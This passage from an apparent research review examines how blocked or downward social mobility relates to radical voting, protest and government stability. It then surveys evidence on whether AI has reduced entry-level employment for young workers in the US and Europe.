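| Dissatisfaction with life | Yes | No |
| Feeling short of money | Yes | No |
| Distrust of politicians | No clear difference | Yes |
| Hostility to immigration | No clear difference | Yes |

Gugushvili and colleagues conclude that life satisfaction and economic insecurity link falling to voting for radical parties, but neither meets the second condition when tested alone. Adding either one to the model reduces the effect of falling from 1.55 to 1.36. However, adding distrust of politicians reduces it by the same amount, even though people who fell were not clearly more distrustful. The sample was also slightly smaller in these tests. It is therefore still unknown how falling is linked to voting for radical parties.

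The estimates suggest that hostility to immigration does not fully explain why people who fell vote for the far right, since they still had 1.3 times the expected odds of doing so after adjustment for all four attitudes. But the evidence on whether falling increases that hostility is inconsistent. Jacobs and Kayser found that downwardly mobile people were more opposed to immigration and to the political system. In the German study, falling was linked to worries about immigration mainly among people without degrees.

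None of these studies measured tolerance of inequality, so they do not test whether it links blocked mobility to radical votes.

### People who think they have fallen

Voters can act on downward mobility only if they have noticed it. *Perceived Social Mobility and Populist Attitudes* (Liñeira and Rico, 2025) used a 2015 survey of 15,229 people in nine European countries. Respondents compared their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". They also rated eight statements measuring populist attitudes, such as hostility to elites.

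People at the "much worse" end scored 0.32 points (0.45 standard deviations) higher on the five-point populism scale than people at the "much better" end, after controls for income, education and political orientation. The pattern appeared in every country. It was stronger among older people, who have less time left to catch up, and about twice as strong among the unemployed as among people in work. It disappeared among people in the top 30% of the income distribution.

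The link was also stronger among better-educated people. Liñeira and Rico argue that qualifications lead people to expect a reward, so missing out seems especially unfair. This finding need not conflict with the weaker AfD support among disappointed German graduates, because left-wing populists also attack elites.

Men and women showed the same pattern, unlike in the German study. Gugushvili and colleagues, who used the higher of the two parents' classes, also found no significant difference between the sexes. The evidence that disappointment matters politically only for men therefore comes mainly from one country and one measure.

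Measures of perceived mobility fit the argument about blocked mobility better than job histories do, but they make cause and effect harder to separate. Someone who already believes that a corrupt elite has cheated the people may judge their own standard of living more harshly.

### People who expect to fall

In *With status decline in sight, voters turn radical right* (2023), Im and colleagues distinguish people who expect their status to fall from people whose status has already fallen. Gugushvili and colleagues cite the paper among the studies suggesting that the threat of decline could matter more than decline itself. The distinction matters for automation because many more people can fear losing a career than actually lose one.

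Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) summarises European studies in which people at higher risk of unemployment were more likely to support the far right. When one member of a household was at high risk, the other was also more likely to support the far right. Rising local rents also increased support, regardless of the rent people themselves paid. The European's *Europe’s shrinking middle class is turning to the radical right* reports research by Judith Derndorfer of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, in which people who felt at risk of leaving the middle class were more likely to support far-right parties.

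These findings may explain why actual short-run losses had so little effect in Jacobs and Kayser's work. Someone who has just lost a job needs help with the bills, which the left promises, while someone who fears losing one still has a position to defend and may prefer a party that promises to keep things as they were. This would also fit the results for rents, since a tenant whose own rent has not changed can still see that she could no longer afford to move within her neighbourhood.

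### Association and causation

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a social class, so all the estimates for voters who fell below their parents or their expected status are associations. Gugushvili and colleagues state that their method cannot establish causes. Poor health in youth, for example, could keep a professional's son out of a professional career and also make him distrust the authorities. Diagonal reference models separate the effect of falling from the effects of the parents' class and the person's own class, but they do not remove the influence of other differences between people, such as health.

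Following the same people over time reduces the influence of stable differences between individuals. UBC Institute for European Studies describes plans to do this for lost jobs and incomes, using panel data from Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. But parents' class never changes, so such data are better at showing the effect of a recent setback than the effect of spending a lifetime in a lower class than one's parents. The findings on local rents have a different advantage, because individual tenants have almost no influence on rents in their area, although they have some choice about where to live.

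Experiments offer firmer evidence about emotions than about votes. *Prospects of Downward Mobility Cause Status Anxiety and Life Dissatisfaction* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on two surveys and two experiments with 2,819 participants in rich countries. The results support the view that expecting downward mobility causes discontent, but they do not establish that discontent leads people to vote for radical parties. In the data from Gugushvili and colleagues, dissatisfaction with life did not predict far-right votes.

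### Whether expectations adjust

Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that the political disruption may be temporary. People who grew up during the long post-war rise in living standards expected to do at least as well as their parents. Later generations may expect less and so be less disappointed by the same job.

Some evidence suggests that comparisons with others matter too. Gugushvili and colleagues found that falling one class was more strongly linked to voting for the far right in countries where many people were rising, and less strongly where many were falling. People may take a setback less personally when it is common. If AI eliminated junior jobs across a whole profession, graduates might feel less singled out than someone who fails while their classmates succeed.

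But expectations adjust more slowly than hiring. A student who chose computer science when junior programmers were in demand may graduate into a market with few openings, having already paid for the degree. Someone starting five years later can choose another subject or expect less from the degree.

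## Low mobility, protest and the survival of governments

People who feel blocked may vote for a radical party but never join a demonstration. Voting takes a few minutes and nobody else needs to know, whereas demonstrating can cost a day's pay or lead to arrest, and it achieves little unless thousands of other people come too. A theory of unrest therefore has to explain why some discontented people act together when most don't.

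### Relative deprivation and the J-curve

The sociologist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions tend to follow a long period of improvement that ends in a sharp reversal, when people's expectations keep rising but their conditions get worse. The theory is called the J-curve because conditions plotted over time form an upside-down J.

The political scientist Ted Gurr made the J-curve part of a wider theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He defined relative deprivation as the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. The gap can open in three ways.

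| Gurr's term | What people expect | What they think they can get | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decremental | Stays the same | Falls | Employers stop hiring junior programmers |
| Aspirational | Rises | Stays the same | More people take degrees, but graduate jobs do not increase |
| Progressive (the J-curve) | Rises | Rises, then falls | Students choose computing in a boom and graduate in a slump |

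The usual objection to explaining revolts by grievance is that grievances are common and revolts are rare. If a third of young adults feel blocked in each of 50 countries and two of the 50 governments fall, the grievance cannot explain why those two fell, because it is the same everywhere. *Grievances or Skills?* (Pellicer, Assaad and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers on social movements came to see grievance as necessary for protest but not sufficient, partly because the most deprived groups seldom take part.

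Whether discontent leads to protest depends partly on organisation, because a union, a party or an online group can tell people when and where to gather. It also depends on what people would otherwise be doing and how harshly the police respond. Gurr also took into account the strength of the government and its opponents. Discontented people may instead emigrate or give up on politics.

### Comparing countries and comparing people

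In *Social Mobility and Political Instability*, Houle (2019) built an indicator of social mobility for more than 100 countries and used it in the first large cross-national test of whether immobility fuels unrest. Countries with low mobility were more likely to have riots, general strikes, anti-government demonstrations, political assassinations, guerrilla warfare, revolutions and civil wars. Houle's explanation is that people probably find immobility even more unfair than inequality. In *New Study Shows Political Unrest Often Starts With Lack of Upward Immobility*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Tyrrell and Kim (2017) write that the risk of unrest came from poor families with little hope of moving up, and that falling status among the wealthy did not add to it.

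Comparisons like this can't easily establish causes. Countries with little mobility may also be poor or badly governed, which could cause unrest by itself. Unrest can also reduce mobility, as when civil wars close schools and ruin businesses. Because mobility between generations changes slowly, it is more useful for predicting which countries are prone to unrest than when unrest will break out. A pattern among countries also does not show that the people who can't move up are the ones who riot.

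*Social Mobility, Protests, and Migration* (Marino, Ramos and Turati, 2026) looked at individuals instead, using surveys of about 80,000 people aged 22 to 50 in 18 Latin American countries between 2002 and 2023. About 13% had less schooling than their better-educated parent. The table compares them with people who had as much schooling as their better-educated parent, after controlling for income, education, political attitudes and other characteristics. Fewer survey rounds covered the last three actions in the table.

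| Action | Share of all respondents | Difference for people with less schooling than their parents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Considered moving abroad | 28% | +2.6 |
| Joined an authorised demonstration | 14% | +1.9 |
| Joined an unauthorised demonstration | 6% | +1.0 |
| Occupied land, a building or a factory | 1% | 0.0 |
| Took part in a riot | 1% | +0.1 |

The evidence on riots is weaker than Marino and colleagues suggest when they conclude that downwardly mobile people express their discontent peacefully. So few people admitted to rioting that the margin of error includes an increase in rioting of about 0.7 percentage points, which would be large compared with the average of 1%.

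The link with demonstrations also depends on the measure and the place. It disappeared when the researchers compared people's rank in schooling with their parents' rank. The link was 3.5 points in the richer half of the countries and close to zero in the poorer half, and a similar analysis of one African survey found none. Respondents reported whether they had ever demonstrated, so some may have done so long before they knew how their lives would turn out.

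Marino and colleagues found a much larger difference for education itself. People with more than 12 years of schooling were 6.3 points more likely to have demonstrated than people with less. If the supermarket graduate's parents never went to university, she would count as upwardly mobile in these data, which compare schooling rather than jobs. But her situation is closer to that of the educated unemployed.

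### Educated people without suitable work

In December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in protest against local officials. Within about a year, uprisings had removed the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. A false rumour spread that Bouazizi had a degree. In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, Campante and Chor think people believed it because so many Tunisian graduates were angry about jobs.

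Eight of the twenty countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010 belonged to the Arab League. Many of them, including Tunisia and Egypt, also had high unemployment. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also expanded schooling, but they had plenty of jobs and no mass protests.

Campante and Chor's explanation is based on opportunity cost, or what a person gives up by protesting. Education provides skills that are useful both at work and in politics. If employers pay well for those skills, spending a day organising a march means losing a lot of income. A programmer might lose $400 by taking the day off, while a graduate working at a supermarket would lose $120. This would explain why educated people react more strongly to a bad economy, even if they are no angrier than everyone else. But losing $120 may be harder for someone with no savings than losing $400 would be for the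 programmer.

The argument implies that a weak job market should affect demonstrations more than voting, because voting takes little time. In surveys from 40 countries between 2005 and 2007, people with at least some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate where schooling had grown quickly, but only where unemployment was also high. Voting showed no such clear pattern.

In *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, Campante and Chor compared people's incomes with those predicted from their education and other characteristics, much as Kurer and van Staalduinen did with occupational status in Germany. Education was more strongly linked to protest among people who earned less than predicted.

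Grievance can lead people to protest even if opportunity cost also matters. In an April 2011 poll in Egypt, 28% of respondents said they had taken part in the protests. Of these, 64% gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave a lack of democracy.

Pellicer and colleagues tested whether educated young people in Egypt and Tunisia were more aggrieved than their less-educated peers. They compared people aged 21 to 29 and, to account for family background, siblings with different amounts of schooling. The better-educated knew more about politics and participated more. They were no less happy or satisfied with their lives, and no more hostile to the state. If anything, they were more content, though this difference tended to disappear when the researchers accounted for family background.

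This is evidence against the idea that education leads to protest by making people unhappy. It is weaker evidence about graduates who can't find suitable work, because the average for all graduates includes those with good careers. It also suggests that governments may misjudge where discontent is greatest. People with little schooling could have worse grievances but lack the knowledge or contacts to express them.

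### When a career route closes

For more than 1,300 years, Chinese families could seek a place in the governing elite through the civil service examinations. The government abolished the exams in September 1905, and the Qing dynasty fell after uprisings in 1911. In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, Bai and Jia (2016) investigated whether the two events were connected.

Each prefecture had a quota for the entry-level examination, and some quotas were much larger than others relative to population. Where the quota per person was high, abolishing the examinations took away the prospects of a larger share of people. Bai and Jia studied 262 prefectures and found that those with higher quotas per person were more likely to have residents who joined revolutionary groups after abolition, and had more uprisings in 1911.

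High-quota prefectures might have been more rebellious for other reasons, such as better schools or richer families, so Bai and Jia also predicted quotas from the number of small rivers and from examination results that predated the quota system. The finding held. The effect was stronger where people had more social ties, so organisation mattered as well as disappointment.

This is the closest historical parallel to a sudden loss of entry-level professional jobs, and it is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of countries. But there are important differences. The Chinese government closed the route by decree, so disappointed candidates knew whom to blame. According to China Data Lab's *Did the End of China’s Examination System Spur Its Revolution?*, a less transparent method of recruitment replaced the examinations. A graduate rejected by several hundred companies, by contrast,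 has no single decision to oppose. Voters in a democracy can also remove a government without a revolution.

### Elite overproduction

The complexity scientist Peter Turchin uses the term "elite overproduction" for growth in the number of ambitious people who cannot get the positions they want. He compares it to a game of musical chairs in which players keep joining but nobody adds chairs. If there are ten chairs and the number of players rises from eleven to twenty, the number of losers rises from one to ten, although the number of players has less than doubled. Taking away chairs has the same effect. If AI cut the chairs from ten to five, six of the original eleven players would lose.

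Turchin thinks some of the people who compete for elite positions and fail become counter-elites, who use their education and contacts to lead other discontented people. His index of political stress multiplies measures of hardship among ordinary people, competition among elites, and weakness in government finances. If all three rise by a quarter, the index almost doubles. In 2010 he forecast growing instability in the United States over the following decade, and riots and anti-government demonstrations did increase.

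Protests also increased in Britain and several other Western European countries, which could mean that all of them faced the same pressures or that something else, such as social media, made protests easier to organise everywhere. One successful forecast isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It is also hard to say who counts as a would-be member of the elite. Many graduates want a secure job and have no interest in power, and a growing economy can create more professional jobs as well as more degrees.

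Many historians doubt that revolutions follow general laws. Even supporters of Turchin's approach limit what they expect from it. *Hypotheses Testing for the Structural-Demographic Model for Political Instability and Social Unrest* describes the model as explaining long-term pressures but not predicting the events that trigger unrest. The model might therefore identify a decade when unrest is likely, but not the month in which a government falls.

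### How mobility can protect both democracies and autocracies

*Social mobility and political transitions* (Leventoǧlu, 2005) models a society of rich and poor families in which children may move from one group to the other. If rich parents think their grandchildren could be poor, they have less to fear from a democracy that taxes the rich. Mobility therefore makes them more willing to concede the vote and less inclined to support a coup later. But poor parents who expect their children to rise have less reason to overthrow an autocracy, so mobility can also keep a dictatorship in power.

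Leventoğlu's *Social Mobility, Middle Class and Political Transitions* sets out a later model that adds a middle class. The upper class rules and cannot make binding promises about future taxes. It can redistribute money during a recession, when revolt threatens, but everyone knows it will stop when the economy recovers. Extending the vote is a more lasting commitment. A revolution succeeds only if the poor start it and the middle class supports it.

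Parents care about their own income and the income they expect for their child. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middle-class family earns 40, which is also the national average, and a poor family earns 10. A revolution would reduce the middle-class parents' income to 32 but guarantee their child 36. Without one, the child has a chance *p* of becoming poor and otherwise stays in the middle class. If the parents give both incomes equal weight, they support revolution when

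32 + 36 > 40 + (40 − 30*p*)

which is true when *p* is above 40%. The poor would gain from a revolution in any case, so the middle class decides the outcome. Once *p* passes 40%, the rulers extend the vote to avoid losing everything. The parents may be living as comfortably as before, and only their fears for their child have changed.

If middle-class families already feel insecure, an autocracy's survival depends on the poor. Even if the middle class would support a revolt, the government can survive as long as the poor expect enough upward mobility to make revolt unattractive.

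In a democracy, the effect of blocked mobility depends on whether middle-class parents think a dictatorship would keep their children from falling. If their children are likely to fall under any system, parents have more reason to keep democracy, because it will redistribute income to those children. If parents think their children would fall under democracy but not under a dictatorship, they have a reason to support a coup. Leventoğlu gives Chile in 1973 as an example of a middle class that felt vulnerable under democracy and supported authoritarian rule. South Korea in 1987 is an example of the reverse. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since many other things were happening in both countries.

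High mobility can threaten democracy too. *Social Mobility and Stability of Democracy* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2018) analyses voters who consider the social positions they will hold later. A middle-class voter who expects to become rich may want to give poorer people less political power, because she will soon disagree with them about taxes.

All these models assume that people judge a political system by how it will affect their family's income. Houle and Miller (2019), in *Social Mobility and Democratic Attitudes*, suggest that people's own experience of mobility may matter more. In surveys from 33 countries in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, this mobility predicted support for democracy, even after controls for education and current economic situation. People's views on redistribution did not explain the link. Houle and Miller propose that people in democracies credit the system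 when they rise and blame it when they fall, and that rising makes people more trusting and independent, and therefore more favourable to democracy.

### The youth protests of 2025

Young people led large protests in Nepal, Madagascar, Morocco, Indonesia, Peru and several other countries in 2025. Channels TV's *Gen Z, A Youth Rebellion Across The Globe* (2025), written by the news agency AFP, mentions frustration with unemployment, poverty and inequality, and reports that two governments were toppled. Nepal's prime minister resigned, and in Madagascar the army took power after some soldiers joined the protesters.

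The immediate causes were local. NDTV's *Nepal To Peru, Morocco And Madagascar*, another version of the AFP report, lists low wages, unemployment and police violence in Indonesia, and corruption and social media bans in Nepal. Protesters in Madagascar first complained about water and power cuts, and those in Morocco about unequal education and health care. Similar protests had begun in Kenya in 2024 over new taxes.

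Jobs became an issue in the protests in several of these countries. In Madagascar the protests widened to cover unemployment, corruption and the cost of living, according to BBC reporting cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, reports that many of the movements wanted limits on elite wealth, investment to create jobs, more money for schools and hospitals, and an end to corruption. None of these accounts lists AI among the demands.

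The Soufan Center (2025), a security think tank, attributes the protests to relative deprivation, which it thinks emerging technologies and greater connectivity have made worse. That is too vague to count as evidence that the protesters had lost jobs to AI, since people can also feel deprived because their phones show them how others live. Nepalis had been sharing pictures of the luxurious lives of politicians' children, whom they called "nepo kids". In Hirschman's terms, they saw others getting ahead and already suspected foul play.

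Unemployment alone does not explain where or when the protests happened. Trust Radio's *Why Gen Zs are rising against governments* cites Reuters figures that put unemployment in Morocco at 35.8% among young people and 19% among graduates. If the two figures cover similar ages, graduates had lower unemployment than other young people, as Pellicer and colleagues might have expected. Youth unemployment in such countries is usually long-standing, so something else must explain why the protests began when they did.

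Part of the answer is that protests were easy to organise. OPB's *From Madagascar to Morocco* (2025) describes how Moroccans planned rallies on TikTok and on Discord, a messaging app popular with gamers. Nepalis had also used Discord.

Repression did not reliably stop protests. ASIS International cites an estimate that Kenyan security forces killed 60 protesters after crowds broke into the grounds of parliament in 2024. Yet thousands demonstrated in 27 of the country's 47 counties in June 2025. Serbia's protests lasted more than a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Global Gen Z Protests Have Shocked and Transformed Governments* describes the future of policy reform as unclear for many of these movements.

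### Where voters can remove a government

Campante and Chor identified 19 countries outside the Middle East where, as in the Arab countries, schooling had grown quickly and unemployment was high. These 19 averaged about 8.3 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.1 for the eight Middle Eastern countries with the same combination. Between 2005 and 2009, 13 of the 19 changed their leader at least once, but only two of the eight did, Iran and Iraq.

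Campante and Chor suggest that elections released pressure that elsewhere built up until it led to revolt. The comparison fits that idea but cannot establish it, because democracies also change leaders when nobody is especially angry. Their more direct evidence comes from leadership changes around the world between 1990 and 2009. Comparing each country with itself over time, they found that leaders were more likely to lose office when unemployment was high, especially if schooling had also been growing fast. This is also a correlation, and it covers both peaceful and violent changes.

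In a rich democracy, a shortage of graduate jobs seems more likely to make governments lose elections than to bring down the political order. Demonstrations may also become more common, since graduates have the skills to organise them and the Latin American link between downward mobility and protest was stronger in the richer countries. There is much less reason to expect riots or a revolution, because the evidence linking them to low mobility comes from comparisons of countries that differ in many other ways, and from a Chinese empire that had no competitive national elections.

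Elections can relieve discontent only if people believe a different government might help them. The disappointed Germans in Kurer and van Staalduinen's study were already less likely to vote for mainstream parties. Houle and Miller present their results as a warning to democracies with declining mobility, including the United States, but their evidence comes from poorer countries, where many democracies are young and people may be quicker to blame the system for their own setbacks. Even so, if voters replace several governments and still see no way to advance, some may begin to blame democracy as well.

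## What AI has done to entry-level jobs

The research on votes and unrest applies to AI only if AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. In American payroll records, employment among young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work has fallen well behind that of other young people since 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this gap is due to AI, and findings from other countries range from a similar decline to none.

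### How junior jobs pay for training

New programmers spend much of their time fixing bugs, and new lawyers spend much of theirs reading documents. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, describe such tasks as the bottom of a career ladder, from which people move up to harder problems or to managing others. Junior employees get supervised practice while doing the employer's routine work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that employers also use these jobs to identify good workers and build a pool of people to promote.

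An example with invented numbers shows how this arrangement can fail. A firm pays a junior $60,000 a year and spends $20,000 a year in senior staff time supervising her. For two years she does routine work worth $70,000 a year. She then stays for two more years, earning $115,000 a year for work worth $130,000. In the right-hand column, AI has halved the value of her routine work, because software can now do much of it.

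| | Routine work worth $70,000 a year | Routine work worth $35,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two junior years | −$20,000 | −$90,000 |
| Two senior years on $115,000 | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Firm's total | +$10,000 | −$60,000 |
| Firm's total if it has to match a rival's offer of $125,000 | −$10,000 | −$80,000 |

The bottom row shows that training could be a bad investment even without AI. A rival that hires the trained worker for $125,000 makes $5,000 a year from her without having paid to train her. Each firm therefore does best by leaving training to others, but if they all cut junior posts, after some years there will be too few seniors to hire. The shortage will push up seniors' pay, but that money goes to the workers, not to the firms that trained them.

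Many firms train people anyway, because staff don't leave for every better offer and some of their skills are useful only at the firm where they learned them. Juniors can also pay for their own training by accepting low wages. But in the right-hand column, a firm that expected no profit from the worker's senior years would have to cut the junior's pay to $15,000, slightly less than full-time pay at the US federal minimum wage. Few graduates could live on that without help from their parents.

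AI could also make juniors more useful. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI takes over some junior tasks and reduces the number of people needed for the rest, but it also helps juniors do work that used to require a senior. In job advertisements from firms that had adopted AI, they found that tasks AI can do were disappearing from junior roles, but they found little sign that firms were giving juniors senior tasks instead.

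### What the payroll figures compare

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which follows several million workers month by month using records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI can do or help with, and splits them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, while nursing aides are not.

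The November 2025 version reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group fell by 16% relative to the least exposed group, after controlling for firm-level shocks. The estimate was 15 log points, which strictly means that the most exposed group shrank by 14% relative to the least exposed, or that the least exposed grew by 16% relative to the most exposed. The controls amount to comparing young people who work for the same firm in the same month. A bank that cut all its staff by a tenth would therefore not change the estimate, but one that cut its young programmers by more than its young security guards would.

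The 19% figure that circulated in late 2026 comes from the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and measures how far young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in other occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other occupations.

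This comparison doesn't control for differences between firms or anything else. Total employment at these ages fell by only about 2%, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that 19% of young people's jobs disappeared. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, calculated in the same way. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The estimate with firm-level controls has become weaker, however. Since the first version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have improved how they match jobs to occupations and filled in many missing job titles. Under the original sample rules, the relative decline in the most exposed group is now about 5%, which is less than half the original estimate and not statistically significant. A broader sample gives a statistically significant decline of about 7%. In both samples, the decline is larger in the second most exposed group, at 11 to 12%, although the most exposed occupations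 should have declined most if AI were the main cause.

Other details do point to AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users of the chatbot Claude mostly hand it whole tasks, but did not fall consistently where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The link with automation was strongest for the youngest workers and faded with age. Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Those already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave, and base pay hardly changed.

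The effect may be smaller in the economy as a whole, since the ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, a change that could be due to chance. In the ADP data, it grew by 13 points. Results from the two sources were close for professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points, and differed most for education, health care and public administration.

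Government employment records show a decline too. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth of industries and states most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

### Interest rates, remote work and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that a general slowdown in hiring may explain some of the apparent loss of entry-level jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they found advertisements for junior and senior jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

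A hiring slowdown can hit the young hardest even if employers don't prefer senior workers. Everyone aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years, so a firm that stopped hiring would soon have nobody of that age, while most of its forty-year-olds would still be there. This could also widen the gap between exposed and other jobs, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so they depend more on people who start work at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree.

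They also tested rival explanations by controlling for other characteristics of occupations. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Characteristics controlled for | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
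| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

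Education matters much more. Controlling for it halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate occupations in general. Or AI may be best at what people learn from books, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates.

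Economists at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, The Daily Upside reports. Managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet, which makes juniors more expensive to employ. This explanation also centers on training, but it doesn't involve AI. The economists Lambert and Schindler reached a similar conclusion using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Much of the link with AI disappeared once they accounted for remote work. But the result depends on the data used. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work mostly disappeared.

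During a pandemic boom, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. If nothing else had been going on, the fall should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

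When AI began to matter is harder to establish. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2026) reports that, with firm-level controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes. Some of the trouble began earlier. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates that reversal to early 2019. Economists at the Cleveland Fed, cited by HR Dive, found that young graduates' advantage over peers without a college education had been shrinking since 2008.

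Meng and Chen compared the recent decline in young workers' employment with the declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They measured how far young workers in industries exposed to AI fell behind young workers elsewhere, and subtracted the same difference for people aged 35 to 44. The result was about 16% for the recent period, 15% for the first recession and 18% for the second. So the industries now exposed to AI were already losing young workers in recessions long before chatbots existed. But older workers in those industries also lost jobs in the earlier recessions, whereas recently their employment has held steady or grown slightly, and the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared.

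*Class of 2026*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, compares graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who have no degree. The graduates' jobs are far more exposed to AI, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. The institute concludes that the main problem is low hiring across all industries. The similar rise is good evidence that AI is not the only cause of graduate unemployment, but it does not rule AI out as a cause. Graduates who can't find office work may take jobs in shops and restaurants that other young people would have had, so AI could raise unemployment in both groups.

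### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is replacing junior workers, firms that use it should be cutting junior jobs faster than other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this with online résumés and job advertisements from about 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025. These adopters made up under 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

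Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors, though they also promoted slightly more of the juniors they had. Employment fell more for junior workers from mid-ranked universities than for those from the most or least prestigious ones.

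The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for firms to have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, since not hiring is easier than dismissing people later. If those managers expected too much too soon, some of the jobs could come back. Firms that adopted AI also differ from other firms in many ways, so they could have cut junior jobs for another reason, although Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that interest rates affected juniors differently at these firms.

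Danish data, however, suggest that chatbots have not reduced early-career employment. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Even at firms that also provided training and their own chatbots, hiring of young people did not change relative to other firms.

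The two studies measure different things. A firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its operations has probably gone further than one that tells its staff they may use a chatbot. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks. A comparison between firms also misses anything that affects all of them. If a company that uses no AI loses customers to one that uses it, or stops hiring juniors because it plans to adopt AI next year, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

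Results from other countries are mixed. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector jobs in Norway up to February 2026. They found declines among young workers in some occupations, such as software development, but across all occupations ranked by exposure to AI, the estimate for the most exposed fifth was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. They also summarise studies from Sweden, Britain and Finland. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% by the first half of 2025, and the researchers thought higher interest rates were partly responsible. The British study found a small decline, mainly in junior and high-wage positions, and the Finnish study found no clear effect.

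Norwegians are among the world's heaviest users of AI, so slow adoption can't easily explain the Norwegian result. Strong employment protection is unlikely to explain it either, because firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

### Graduate unemployment and underemployment

According to the New York Fed, unemployment among recent American graduates fell from 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 5.2% in its latest figures, reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Underemployment, the share of those in work whose jobs do not typically require a degree, was 42.5% in both periods.

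A graduate working in a supermarket counts as employed, so she appears in the underemployment figure but not the unemployment figure. But the underemployment figure also includes many people who will move on to graduate jobs within a few years, and it was high long before generative AI. The Economic Policy Institute notes that underemployment was higher in the years after the 2008–09 recession, and even in 2017, than it is today.

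Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was searching for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in the summer of 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to their figures as reported in TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had not risen significantly relative to the rate among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this conclusion.

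These results are compatible with the payroll data. If a graduate gives up on programming and becomes a teacher, the number of young people in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The graduate has a job, but the route into the occupation they trained for is still blocked.

### A late start or a lower career

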